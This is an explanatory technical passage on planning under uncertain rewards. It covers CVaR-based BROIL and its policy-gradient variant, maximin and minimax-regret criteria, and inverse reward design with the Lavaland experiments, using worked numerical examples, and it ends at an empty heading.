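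The confidence level covers only sampling error. A bound with 95 per cent confidence describes the posterior, so it is only as good as the prior and the model of the demonstrator. The bound also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the regret of every other policy by ten. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features and requiring the absolute weights to add up to 1. This also changes the relative sizes of the losses under different rewards. In the park, choosing the wrong route loses 3 points both when crossing is worth +2 and when it is worth −4. After normalisation, the loss is 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

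Brown and Niekum's companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), gives an example of how the bound could be used. Suppose a hospital robot has a factory-set routine for lifting patients out of bed, and a patient has an unusual back injury. A nurse demonstrates the lift, and the robot bounds the regret of its routine under the rewards that would explain the demonstration. If the bound is too high, the robot can look for a better routine or ask for more demonstrations. Later, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to choose which questions to ask the demonstrator, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses VaR bounds to decide when the robot has seen enough demonstrations.

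Brown and Niekum propose improving a policy by hill climbing. Their method generates variations on the current policy, keeps the one with the lowest bound, and repeats until no variation is better. The bound never rises, but the search can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours even if a better one exists elsewhere.

### Why it is hard to plan with value at risk

A small example shows how such a search gets stuck. Suppose there are three routes and three equally likely reward functions. Each route is worth −10 under a different one of the rewards and 0 under the other two. Suppose also that the tail is 40 per cent, large enough to contain one reward but not two.

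| Policy | Returns under the three rewards | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first route | −10, 0, 0 | 0 | −8.33 |
| First or second route, evenly | −5, −5, 0 | −5 | −5 |
| All three routes, evenly | −3.33, −3.33, −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 |

Each single route has a VaR of 0, but an even mixture of two has a VaR of −5. A search that changes the policy gradually would have to pass through worse policies to get from one route to another. In a larger problem, the local maxima have different VaRs, and the search may end at a low one. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a mixture is never lower than the average of its parts' CVaRs, weighted by their shares of the mixture.

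Maximising VaR amounts to choosing which reward functions to ignore, then finding the policy with the best worst case over the rest. The second step is easy, but with 1,000 posterior samples and a 5 per cent tail, there are about 10^85 ways to choose the 50 samples to ignore. Delage and Mannor proved in 2010 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards even when the planner knows all the transition probabilities. One approximation, from *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), replaces the problem with a worst-case one. Brown and colleagues maximise CVaR instead.

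### Deriving BROIL

BROIL looks for the policy π that maximises a weighted average of expected return and CVaR:

λ × E[X] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[X]

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the planner maximises expected return, which is the same as planning with the posterior mean. At λ = 0 it optimises only for the tail.

Expected return is easy to handle because it is a weighted sum of occupancies. CVaR is harder, because the reward functions that make up the tail depend on the policy, and the planner is still choosing the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem for investment portfolios. They rewrote CVaR as the result of a maximisation over one extra number, σ:

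CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) }

Here (σ − X)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which X falls below σ, or zero if it doesn't. Raising σ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the shortfall in every case where X is below σ, which lowers the expression by P(X < σ) / (1 − α) times that amount. Raising σ therefore increases the expression until the probability of a return below σ reaches 1 − α, which happens at the VaR. At that point the expression equals the VaR minus the average shortfall within the tail, which is the average return in the tail.

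For the park we only have to try the three possible returns:

- σ = −4 gives −4, because no return is lower.
- σ = 0 gives 0 − 0.0274 × 4 / 0.05 = −2.19.
- σ = 2 gives 2 − (0.0274 × 6 + 0.422 × 2) / 0.05 ≈ −18.2.

The maximum is −2.19, at σ = 0, which agrees with the direct calculation. A common textbook definition of CVaR, the average of all returns at or below the VaR, is correct only for continuous distributions. In the park it would give −0.24, because it would include all the cases with a return of 0, which make up 42 per cent of the posterior. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions that consist of separate scenarios, as posterior samples do.

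The next step is to write the whole problem in terms of occupancies. Let the posterior samples be R_1 to R_N, with probabilities p_1 to p_N, usually 1/N each. The planner chooses the occupancies u(s, a), the number σ and one shortfall z_i for each sample in order to maximise

λ Σ_i p_i v_i + (1 − λ) × [σ − Σ_i p_i z_i / (1 − α)]

subject to the following conditions:

- v_i = Σ u(s, a) × R_i(s, a), so v_i is the policy's return under sample i.
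- z_i ≥ σ − v_i and z_i ≥ 0. The objective subtracts each z_i, so the best solution makes it as small as these conditions allow, and that is exactly the shortfall.
- Σ_a u(s, a) = P_0(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) × u(s′, a′) for every state s, where P_0(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′.
- u(s, a) ≥ 0.

The third condition ensures that some policy produces these occupancies. The expected visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted later arrivals.

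The objective and all the conditions are linear, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves in polynomial time. Brown and colleagues solved cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. To turn the solution into a policy, they divide each occupancy by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b)

In the park there is one state, and with γ = 0.9 the third condition makes the two occupancies add up to 10. Every return is then ten times its value for a single trip, so we can compare the routes on one trip. Crossing has an expected return of 0.99 and a CVaR of −2.19. The detour is worth −1 under every reward function, so both of its figures are −1. The planner crosses if

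0.99λ − 2.19(1 − λ) > −1

that is, if λ is above about 0.37. Mixing the routes doesn't help, because a policy that crosses with probability q has a CVaR of −1 − 1.19q, which only falls as q rises.

The threshold depends strongly on the size of the tail:

| Tail | VaR of crossing | CVaR of crossing | Planner crosses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4 | −4.00 | λ > 0.60 |
| 5% | 0 | −2.19 | λ > 0.37 |
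| 10% | 0 | −1.10 | λ > 0.05 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.55 | always |

If the tail is larger than about 11 per cent, crossing has both the better CVaR and the better mean, so the value of λ does not affect the choice.

### Measuring losses against the demonstrator

BROIL can also work with a policy's margin over the demonstrator instead of its return. The quantity X is then the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. In the linear programme, v_i becomes

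v_i = Σ [u(s, a) − u_E(s, a)] × R_i(s, a)

where u_E is the demonstrator's occupancy, and nothing else changes. The full policy of the demonstrator is rarely available, so Brown and colleagues estimate the second term from the recorded demonstrations.

In the park, the recorded demonstration is a single crossing, so a planner that crosses matches it and has a margin of 0 under all three reward functions. The detour has a margin of −3, −1 or +3, with an average of −1.99 and a CVaR of −3. This version therefore crosses at every value of λ, whereas the version based on returns takes the detour at low values.

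Copying the demonstrator always has a margin of zero, so in this version the only risk comes from departing from the demonstrations. As Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) explain in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, if the policy and the demonstrator encounter a feature of the environment equally often, the unknown reward for that feature cancels out. The planner then imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain, and can still improve on the demonstrator where the reward is nearly certain under the posterior.

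The margin version makes sense if the demonstrator is a competent expert whose results would be acceptable, but it is less suitable if the demonstrator may have made a mistake. In the park, the demonstrator made a mistake in the −4 case, and the margin version does not penalise the planner for repeating it.

### Planning without a list of states

The linear programme needs a finite list of states and actions, and it needs the transition probabilities. A robot arm has neither. Javed and colleagues adapted BROIL to such tasks by combining it with policy gradients, a family of training methods for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. These methods run the current policy, record what happened, and adjust the parameters so that actions that turned out well become more likely. The adapted method, PG-BROIL, repeats five steps:

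1. Run the current policy several times. Each recorded run is a rollout.
2. Score every rollout under all N sampled reward functions, and average over the rollouts to estimate the policy's return v_i under each reward.
3. Find the edge of the tail, σ*, by trying each v_i in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The formula is piecewise linear in σ, with corners at the v_i, so one of them must give the maximum.
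4. Give each recorded action a weight that counts the rewards in the tail more heavily.
5. Change the policy's parameters in the direction that makes actions with high weights more likely.

The weight of action a in state s is

w(s, a) = Σ_i p_i × A_i(s, a) × [λ + (1 − λ) / (1 − α) × 1(v_i ≤ σ*)]

A_i(s, a) is the advantage, which measures how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in state s under reward i. The last factor is 1 if reward i belongs to the tail and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.5 and a 5 per cent tail, a reward in the tail is weighted by 10.5 times its probability, and any other reward by half its probability. At λ = 1 the weights reduce to the advantage under the posterior mean, so the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient. Scoring under many rewards takes extra computation but no extra runs in the environment, which are usually the bottleneck.

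The formula needs a correction when a large part of the posterior gives a return exactly at the edge of the tail. In the park, a return of 0 has a probability of 42 per cent, but only 2.26 percentage points of that fit in the tail alongside the −4 case. The formula as printed counts the whole 42 per cent. At λ = 0, it would push the policy towards crossing, even though crossing has the lower CVaR. Counting only the part that fits pushes the policy in the right direction. The error is negligible with many samples that all have different returns.

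Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable when λ was close to zero. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower expected return and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, even though its objective was to maximise CVaR alone. They suspect the cause is an abrupt switch in the formula, which counts a reward function fully in the CVaR term on one side of σ* and not at all on the other. A small tail also provides few reward functions to learn from. In the experiments with demonstrations, they kept 20 posterior samples, so a 5 per cent tail contained only one reward function.

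As a smoother alternative they tried the entropic risk measure:

entropic risk = −(1/a) × log Σ_i p_i × exp(−a × v_i)

A smoother alternative to CVaR has no cutoff between the reward functions that count and those that don't. It weights each reward function in proportion to p_i × exp(−a × v_i), where p_i is the reward function's probability and v_i is the policy's value under it. A reward function therefore counts more the worse the policy does under it, and a larger a makes the planner more cautious. The results were similar to those with CVaR, not the improvement that was hoped for.

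For a single crossing in the park, the entropic risk is −0.69 with a = 1 and −2.20 with a = 2, which is almost the same as the CVaR over the worst 5 per cent. But the choice of a depends on the units of the reward, unlike the tail size. If all rewards become ten times larger, a must become ten times smaller to give the same plan. Javed and colleagues set a to 0.001 in one task and 1 in another.

The entropic measure also differs from CVaR when the planner can randomise. With λ = 0 and a = 2, the best policy in the park under the entropic measure crosses on 30 per cent of trips, whereas CVaR over the worst 5 per cent rules out crossing altogether. This is because a small probability of crossing changes the returns only slightly, and for small changes the entropic measure is close to the plain average, which favours crossing. A similar effect may explain why the robot in the navigation task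 cut through the edge of a risky region under the entropic measure but avoided it entirely under CVaR.

### When a coin toss looks like a hedge

A policy that crosses on 30 per cent of trips mixes the two options across trips, but on any one trip the walker either crosses or doesn't. Whether randomising reduces risk therefore depends on how often the policy runs and who bears the results.

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. Route A gives a reward of +10 under the first and −10 under the second, and route B gives the reverse. A third route gives −1 under both. The agent makes a single trip, and the tail is again 5 per cent.

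| Policy | Return under the first reward | Return under the second reward | CVaR over the returns | Average of the worst 5% of single trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | +10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Third route | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

BROIL chooses the coin toss for every λ below 1 because its expected return is 0 under both rewards. But each trip still ends at +10 or −10 with equal probability, just as it would if the agent took route A. BROIL rejects the third route, which is much safer for someone who must avoid losing 10 points.

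This happens because BROIL first averages over the agent's coin tosses, which gives one return for each reward function, and only then finds the tail of those returns. PG-BROIL does the same when it averages the rollouts' scores in its second step. These methods leave out the risk from chance events, including the coin tosses.

Tossing the coin again each morning can provide a real hedge over many trips. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 23 under either reward function, whereas always taking route A gives +100 or −100. An agent that tosses the coin once and then keeps to the same route also ends at +100 or −100. Both ways of randomising have an occupancy of 5 on each route, so they are equivalent in the linear programme. The rule for recovering the policy happens to give the safer one, which tosses again each morning.

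Spreading the trips over many agents has a similar effect on the combined result. If a company sends out a thousand robots and each tosses its own coin, the average result per robot will be close to 0, so the company has hedged, but about half of its customers still lose 10 points. Brown and colleagues illustrate BROIL with a factory that has many machines with expensive parts. The most cautious policy there replaces the parts of ageing machines only with some probability. This is a sensible hedge for a factory owner who cares about the total cost, but the same policy would be a gamble if applied to one patient's treatment.

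One remedy is to treat each combination of a rollout and a reward function as a separate outcome and take the tail over all of them. In the example, the coin toss would then have a CVaR of −10 and the planner would choose the third route. PG-BROIL already computes the necessary scores. However, the planner would then also guard against ordinary chance events, which the user may not want. This change isn't possible in the linear programme, because occupancies record only averages. One could instead forbid randomised policies, but this turns the linear programme into a search over separate combinations of actions and rules out the hedges that do work.

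### Who should choose the risk level

Brown and colleagues let users choose λ according to their tolerance for risk. Brown and Niekum say α should reflect how catastrophic a failure could be and how risk-averse the user is, and note that values of 0.9 and above are common. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* describes 0.05 as a common choice for the probability of missing the guaranteed return, because it gives a meaningful guarantee without too much caution. These conventions don't determine which value a particular user should choose.

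One can argue for setting λ to 1, which removes all caution. If the reward of −4 already expresses how bad it is to trample a new lawn, and the probability of 2.7 per cent is right, the average already gives the damage its proper weight. Counting it again requires a reason. The reward, which comes from a few everyday choices, might understate harm that is irreversible or falls on other people. The user might not trust the probabilities of rare cases. Or the operator may owe the person who would bear the loss a guarantee, which an average can't provide.

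Few users could say whether their λ is 0.3 or 0.4, but they can judge the exchange rate it implies between expected return and CVaR. Taking the detour gives up 1.99 points of expected return and gains 1.19 points of CVaR, an average of 1.67 points given up for each point gained. At λ = 0.37, the planner just accepts this rate. Users can also judge the probabilities that the planner is in effect using. At λ = 0.37 and a 5 per cent tail, it behaves like a planner that maximises expected return but believes the lawn has a 35 per cent chance of being newly seeded. A user can ask whether the reasons for caution justify going from 2.7 to 35 per cent. It may be simplest to compute the plans for several values of λ, show the user the expected return and CVaR of each, and let the user choose.

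The user has to choose λ before anyone knows the true reward function. Javed and colleagues report results for the λ that worked best in the test, which was 0.8 for a rubbish-collecting robot and 0.3 for a boxing game. Selecting λ this way requires scores under the true reward, and the difference between the two values suggests that a setting from one task won't carry over to another.

A tail should also contain enough posterior samples to give a stable average. A 5 per cent tail contains 50 samples if there are a thousand in total, but only one if there are 20. The average over a small tail also depends heavily on the prior. If the seeded lawn had a prior probability of 10 per cent instead of a third, with the rest split evenly between the other two cases, its posterior probability would be 0.6 per cent. Crossing would then have a CVaR of −0.50 over the worst 5 per cent, and the planner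 would cross at every λ. Whoever sets the tail size should therefore check how the decision changes under other reasonable priors.

The user isn't always the right person to decide. The passenger of a self-driving car gains from a faster trip, while pedestrians bear part of the risk. Banking offers a precedent for regulating such choices. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* points out that VaR plays a key role in the capital requirements of the Basel Accord. For systems that endanger other people, a regulator could fix the tail size and a minimum CVaR, and let users choose λ, limited to policies that meet the minimum. The regulator would also have to deal with randomised policies. If the minimum in the park were −2, a policy that crosses on 84 per cent of trips would meet it, although randomising makes no individual crossing safer.

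If there is no good reason to choose a particular tail size, or the posterior's small probabilities may be unreliable, a planner can optimise for the worst case. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that this is the same as planning with VaR at α = 1. In the park, CVaR equals the worst-case value once the tail is smaller than 2.7 per cent. Crossing then counts as −4, and it would still count as −4 if the seeded lawn were less probable, as long as it remained possible.

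## What changes when the plan must hold up under the worst plausible reward?

A worst-case planner lists the reward functions that it still considers possible, finds the lowest return each policy could have on that list, and chooses the policy for which this lowest return is highest. Decision theorists call the rule maximin. If v_i = Σ u(s, a) × R_i(s, a) is the return of a policy under posterior sample i, the planner looks for

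max over policies of min(v_1, v_2, …, v_N)

The posterior probabilities don't appear in this formula, so in the park maximin takes the detour however improbable the newly seeded lawn is.

Without the probabilities, the plan depends on how many samples the planner draws. A set of twenty samples misses the −4 more than half the time, and the planner then crosses. A set of a thousand almost always includes it, so the planner takes the detour. Under a posterior with no lowest reward, such as a Gaussian, the worst case keeps falling as the planner draws more samples, whereas CVaR converges.

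### A game against the reward function

The maximin approach entered the field through a game. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For a car, the features might be speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make the policy look worst beside the expert who gave the demonstrations:

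max over π of min over w of Σ_k w_k × [μ_k(π) − μ_k(expert)]

Here μ_k is the expected discounted total of feature k. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy does worst relative to the expert. The learner can get 0 by copying the expert, so the value of the game is never negative. If the value is positive, the learner's policy beats the expert on every feature, and therefore under every allowed reward.

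Such a gain is possible only because the learner is told which features are good. Syed and Schapire advise a user who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad to include it twice, once with its sign reversed. If the user does this for every feature, any gain on one is a loss on its reversed copy, so the value of the game is 0 and the learner has to match the expert's totals.

The MWAL algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then raises the weights of the features on which that policy did badly relative to the expert, and repeats. It returns a random mixture of all the policies it found. In a simulated driving test, one expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. An earlier algorithm that matched the expert's feature totals reproduced this behavior. MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions and stayed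 on the road. It drove the same way without an expert, when the comparison term was set to zero, so this result came from the signs of the features and not from the demonstrations.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated planning with a single linear programme, LPAL. It chooses the occupancies u and a number B in order to

maximise B, subject to B ≤ Σ u(s, a) × R_k(s, a) − (the expert's return under R_k) for every k

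together with the usual conditions that make u the occupancy of some policy. Each R_k is the reward function that counts only feature k. B can rise only as far as the smallest margin allows, so maximising it solves the game. In grid environments with 2,304 states and as many features, LPAL needed 11 seconds to reach 95 per cent of the expert's return, while the fastest version of MWAL needed 1,128.

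LPAL did worse than MWAL when the driving expert was far from optimal, going as fast as possible but careless about everything else. Averaged over 10,000 random weightings of the features, the expert's return was 8.25, LPAL's was 8.84 and MWAL's was 9.83. No policy can beat this expert on speed, so the best possible worst-case margin over the expert is 0. Every policy that matches the expert's speed and does no worse on the other two features reaches that margin, whether it has many collisions or none. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL breaks such ties badly. A planner with a posterior could break them with a second linear programme that maximises expected return among the policies tied on the worst case.

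### The zero of each reward

One can use LPAL's programme with posterior samples in place of the single-feature rewards. It then belongs to a family of problems that differ only in a number c_i, which the planner subtracts from every policy's return under sample i:

maximise B, subject to B ≤ v_i − c_i for every i

Plain maximin sets every c_i to 0. The comparison with an expert sets c_i to the expert's return under R_i. Minimax regret sets c_i to the highest return any policy can have under R_i.

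The choice of c_i would make no difference to a planner that uses the posterior mean, because subtracting it lowers the expected return of every policy equally. It can reverse a worst-case choice. Suppose policies A and B have these returns under two equally likely reward functions, and the planner must pick one of them:

| Case | Returns of A | Returns of B | Maximin | Minimax regret | Highest average |
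|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 0 | 5, 4 | B | A | A |
| 20 added under the second reward | 10, 20 | 5, 24 | A | A | A |
| Second reward multiplied by 10 | 10, 0 | 5, 40 | B | B | B |

In the original case, A's lowest return is 0 and B's is 4, so maximin picks B. After the addition they are 10 and 5, so maximin picks A. CVaR over the worst 5 per cent also switches from B to A, because each reward function has half the posterior probability and the tail therefore contains only each plan's lower return. In both cases the regrets are 0 and 4 for A, and 5 and 0 for B, so minimax regret picks A.

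We can't tell from the demonstrations which case is right. With γ = 0.9, adding 20 to every return means adding 2 to the reward at every step. This raises every action value by 20, which leaves the Boltzmann likelihood unchanged, so only the prior determines where the reward's zero lies. Each posterior sample may therefore have a different, arbitrary level, and a maximin planner compares those levels as though they were evidence.

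*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the choice of which option to set to 0 can easily decide a plan. If one of two options is set to 0 under every sample, a worst-case planner chooses it unless the other option is better under all of them. In the park, setting the detour to 0 makes crossing worth 3, 1 or −3, so the planner takes the detour. Setting crossing to 0 instead makes the detour worth −3, −1 or 3, so the planner crosses.

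Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best when an episode can end early, because a longer episode collects the constant more often. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps or in six, each step has a reward of −1, the longer route earns a bonus of 3, and there is no discounting. The return is −2 for the short route and −3 for the long one. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes these to 0 and 3, which reverses the best choice. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a beta of 1 would take the short route 73 per cent of the time under the first reward and 5 per cent under the second. Demonstrations in such tasks therefore contain evidence about the constant, and nobody should adjust it for convenience. Subtracting c_i remains safe because it lowers every policy's total return by the same amount, however long the episode lasts.

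### The unit of each reward

The last row of the table shows the sensitivity to units that Boutilier described in 2003. When the second reward function is multiplied by 10, a planner that averages switches from A to B. Using regret doesn't remove this sensitivity, because B's advantage under the second reward grows from 4 to 40 and outweighs A's advantage of 5 under the first.

Fixing beta at the same value for every posterior sample gives some protection. The Boltzmann model depends on beta times the reward, so a shared beta puts all the sampled rewards in the same unit. A difference of 1/beta between two action values makes the better action e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. Multiplying a reward function by 10 therefore makes the predicted mistakes much rarer and changes the likelihood. If the shared beta is wrong and the prior doesn't favour any particular scale, all the rewards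 are too large or too small by the same factor, which doesn't change any of the choices in the table.

The protection fails if the demonstrator hardly ever makes a mistake. Ten crossings in ten trips have a probability of 0.62 if crossing is 3 points better than the detour, and almost 1 if it is 30 points better. An even larger advantage would fit just as well, so only the prior caps the scale. The protection also fails if beta is unknown and may vary between samples, because a larger beta with smaller rewards then explains the same behaviour. In both cases, a planner should check whether its choice stays the same when individual samples are rescaled by a reasonable amount.

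### Minimising the largest regret

Leonard Savage discussed minimax regret in 1954 without endorsing it. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to planning with uncertain rewards. Their objective is

min over π of max over R of [best return under R − return of π under R]

where R may be any reward function in a given set. They use sets defined by upper and lower limits on the reward of each state and action. If the solution has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function in the set is true.

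Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to maximin because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function. The two criteria differ most when every policy does badly under one of the reward functions. Suppose policy A returns 10 and 0 under two reward functions, while B returns 0.2 and 0.1. Maximin selects B, which returns 0.1 more than A under the second function but 9.8 less under the first, whereas minimax regret selects A.

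A planner that may randomise can do better than either policy alone. In the table's original case, following A with probability 5/9 and B otherwise limits the expected regret to 2.2 under both reward functions, compared with 4 for A alone. Adding 20 to the second reward doesn't change these probabilities, but multiplying it by 10 lowers the probability of following A to 1/9.

For a list of posterior samples, the computation is simple because it only requires solving the planning problem once per sample to find c_i, then solving the linear programme above. A set defined by limits is harder because it contains infinitely many reward functions. Regan and Boutilier start with a few reward functions and find the policy with the lowest maximum regret over them. They then search the whole set for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, add it to the list, and repeat until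 the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already listed. The search requires an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, so their exact method works only for small problems.

Two later papers by Regan and Boutilier make the search faster. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* uses the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* reports that there are usually so many of these policies that the advantage is lost. Its method therefore adds and removes policies while questioning the user about the reward.

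In their 2009 experiments, Regan and Boutilier tested whether regret is a good basis for choosing such questions. Each question asked whether a particular reward was above or below a certain number. In random environments with 50 unknown rewards, questions chosen with minimax regret led to a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 answers on average. Questions chosen with maximin worked less well, even when the results were scored by worst-case return. In a task of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 pairs of states and actions, the minimax regret questions brought regret almost to zero after 200 answers. They covered only 12 per cent of the pairs, compared with 68 per cent for the maximin questions. A program with access to the true rewards gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show how well people could answer.

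Minimax regret has two weaknesses. First, it also discards the probabilities. Crossing the park has a maximum regret of 3, if the lawn is newly seeded, and so does the detour, if the path is a welcome shortcut. The two routes therefore rank equally, although the first case has a probability of 2.7 per cent and the second 55 per cent. Second, adding an option can change the choice even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose a third policy, C, returns 0 and 7 in the original case of the table. The maximum regrets become 7 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C, so the choice switches from A to B.

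### Treating a written reward as evidence

The most influential use of worst-case planning with a posterior starts from a written reward function instead of demonstrations. People usually write reward functions with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function doesn't cover lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that optimizes this function as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

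Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as an observation about the true one. The model assumes that the designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Beta now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, its return is w · φ, where φ contains the expected feature totals of the robot's behaviour in training under the written reward. Bayes' theorem then gives

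P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer of a park robot can set the reward for crossing to +5 or −5, with −1 for the detour. The robot crosses if she writes +5 and takes the detour if she writes −5. If she writes +5 and beta is 1, the posterior is the same as after one observed crossing. The value +5 doesn't matter in itself, because the method uses only the behaviour it produces.

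The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total in φ is 0 whichever reward function the designer writes, and the weight of lava cancels from the likelihood. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 in the prior, it is still equally likely to be worth each in the posterior. The posterior mean is 0, so a planner that uses it drives through lava as readily as the literal robot does. A worst-case planner counts lava as −10 and goes around it.

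Z(w) is hard to compute because each reward function that the designer might have written is a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible written rewards. The other replaces the sum over written rewards with a sum over possible routes, raised to the power beta. This amounts to running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had seen beta demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces. In both versions, adding a constant to any feature throughout the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, so a written reward doesn't determine the zero point either.

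### The Lavaland experiments

The 2017 experiments took place on grid maps with a target, dirt, grass and lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered at least one lava cell, and compared planning with inverse reward design to taking the written reward literally. There were four versions of the task:

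- The robot could recognise each type of ground, including lava, but the training maps contained no lava.
- The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that trusted only the first would go to the lava to collect the reward.
- The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the type of ground, and none of the numbers indicated lava directly. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear function to 1,000 examples of these three.
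- The numbers were the same, but a classifier first labelled each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the reward depended on the label.

Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in the first two versions and did about as well in the third. The fourth was much harder for every method. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes classified it as a target, which removed the evidence that the cell was unusual before the planner could use it. In all these experiments, the designer was a program. Caution could only help because the unfamiliar ground was always dangerous.

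The planner behind these results used a list of posterior samples, which required two choices that the maximin formula leaves open. The first was whether to take the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses gravel and then moss. One sample makes gravel worth −2 and moss 0, and another makes gravel 0 and moss −2. The whole route is worth −2 under either sample, but the worst values for each step add up to −4. If another route has rewards that are the same under both samples and total −3, a planner that takes the worst case over whole routes chooses the gravel and moss, while one that takes it at each step chooses the other route.

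Judging each step by its own worst case assumes a combination of losses that no single sample predicts. In a preliminary comparison, it still led to substantially fewer visits to lava than judging whole routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that their approximate posterior was the reason. The step-by-step method works even if one sample makes lava bad and another makes some other ground bad, while judging whole routes requires a single sample that gets everything right. If they are correct, the extra caution made up for a poor set of samples, and a better set might make it unnecessary. Regan and Boutilier reject using a separate worst case at each step to calculate regret, because it gives the imaginary opponent too much power.

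The second question was the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

- The starting state is worth 0 under every sample. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain, which suits a robot in a garden better than a car on a motorway.
- The average features from training are worth 0. The robot then tries to behave as it would have behaved in training.
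- Each sample has its own reference, c_i = log of the sum of exp(w_i · φ(ξ)) over all possible routes ξ. The planner then looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

The training features worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is because the test maps were similar to the training maps, so a route much like those in training was usually possible. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation.

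### Asking about the lava

A worst-case planner also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expect the main remedy to be asking the designer questions. In active inverse reward design, a 2019 method for doing this, the designer compares several reward functions and chooses the one that produces the best behaviour in a training environment.

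*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended this to robots already deployed. The robot groups the environments it encounters into batches. Each question offers the designer several reward functions, and the designer picks the best one for each environment in the batch. The robot updates its posterior after each answer and plans cautiously until it has learned enough.

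In tests on 12 × 12 grids, a program given the true reward function simulated the designer. The older method came close to the best possible return after about 50 questions in a single environment, but never identified the true reward function exactly. The batch method identified it after 30 answers with five environments and five questions per batch, and after 10 answers with ten environments per batch. It needed about 40 answers when each new batch introduced features the robot had never seen. Liampas also reports the 30 and 10 answers as 6 questions and 1 question, but the number of answers is the better measure of effort because the designer must answer each question once for every environment.

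Liampas compared planning with the worst reward among 10 or 100 samples, taken separately for each state, to a simpler cautious method that uses the average reward minus its variance across samples. Subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of low regret and low variance. All the cautious planners gave up a lot of reward while the posterior was still wide, and some stayed close to the start instead of going to the goal. Liampas calls this "blindness to success".

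The variance penalty can also make the planner reject an option that is better under every sample. Suppose one option is worth 0 for certain, and another is worth 1 or 5 with equal probability. The second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its score (mean minus variance) is −1 and the planner chooses the first. Maximin, CVaR and minimax regret never favor an option that is worse under every sample.

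### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

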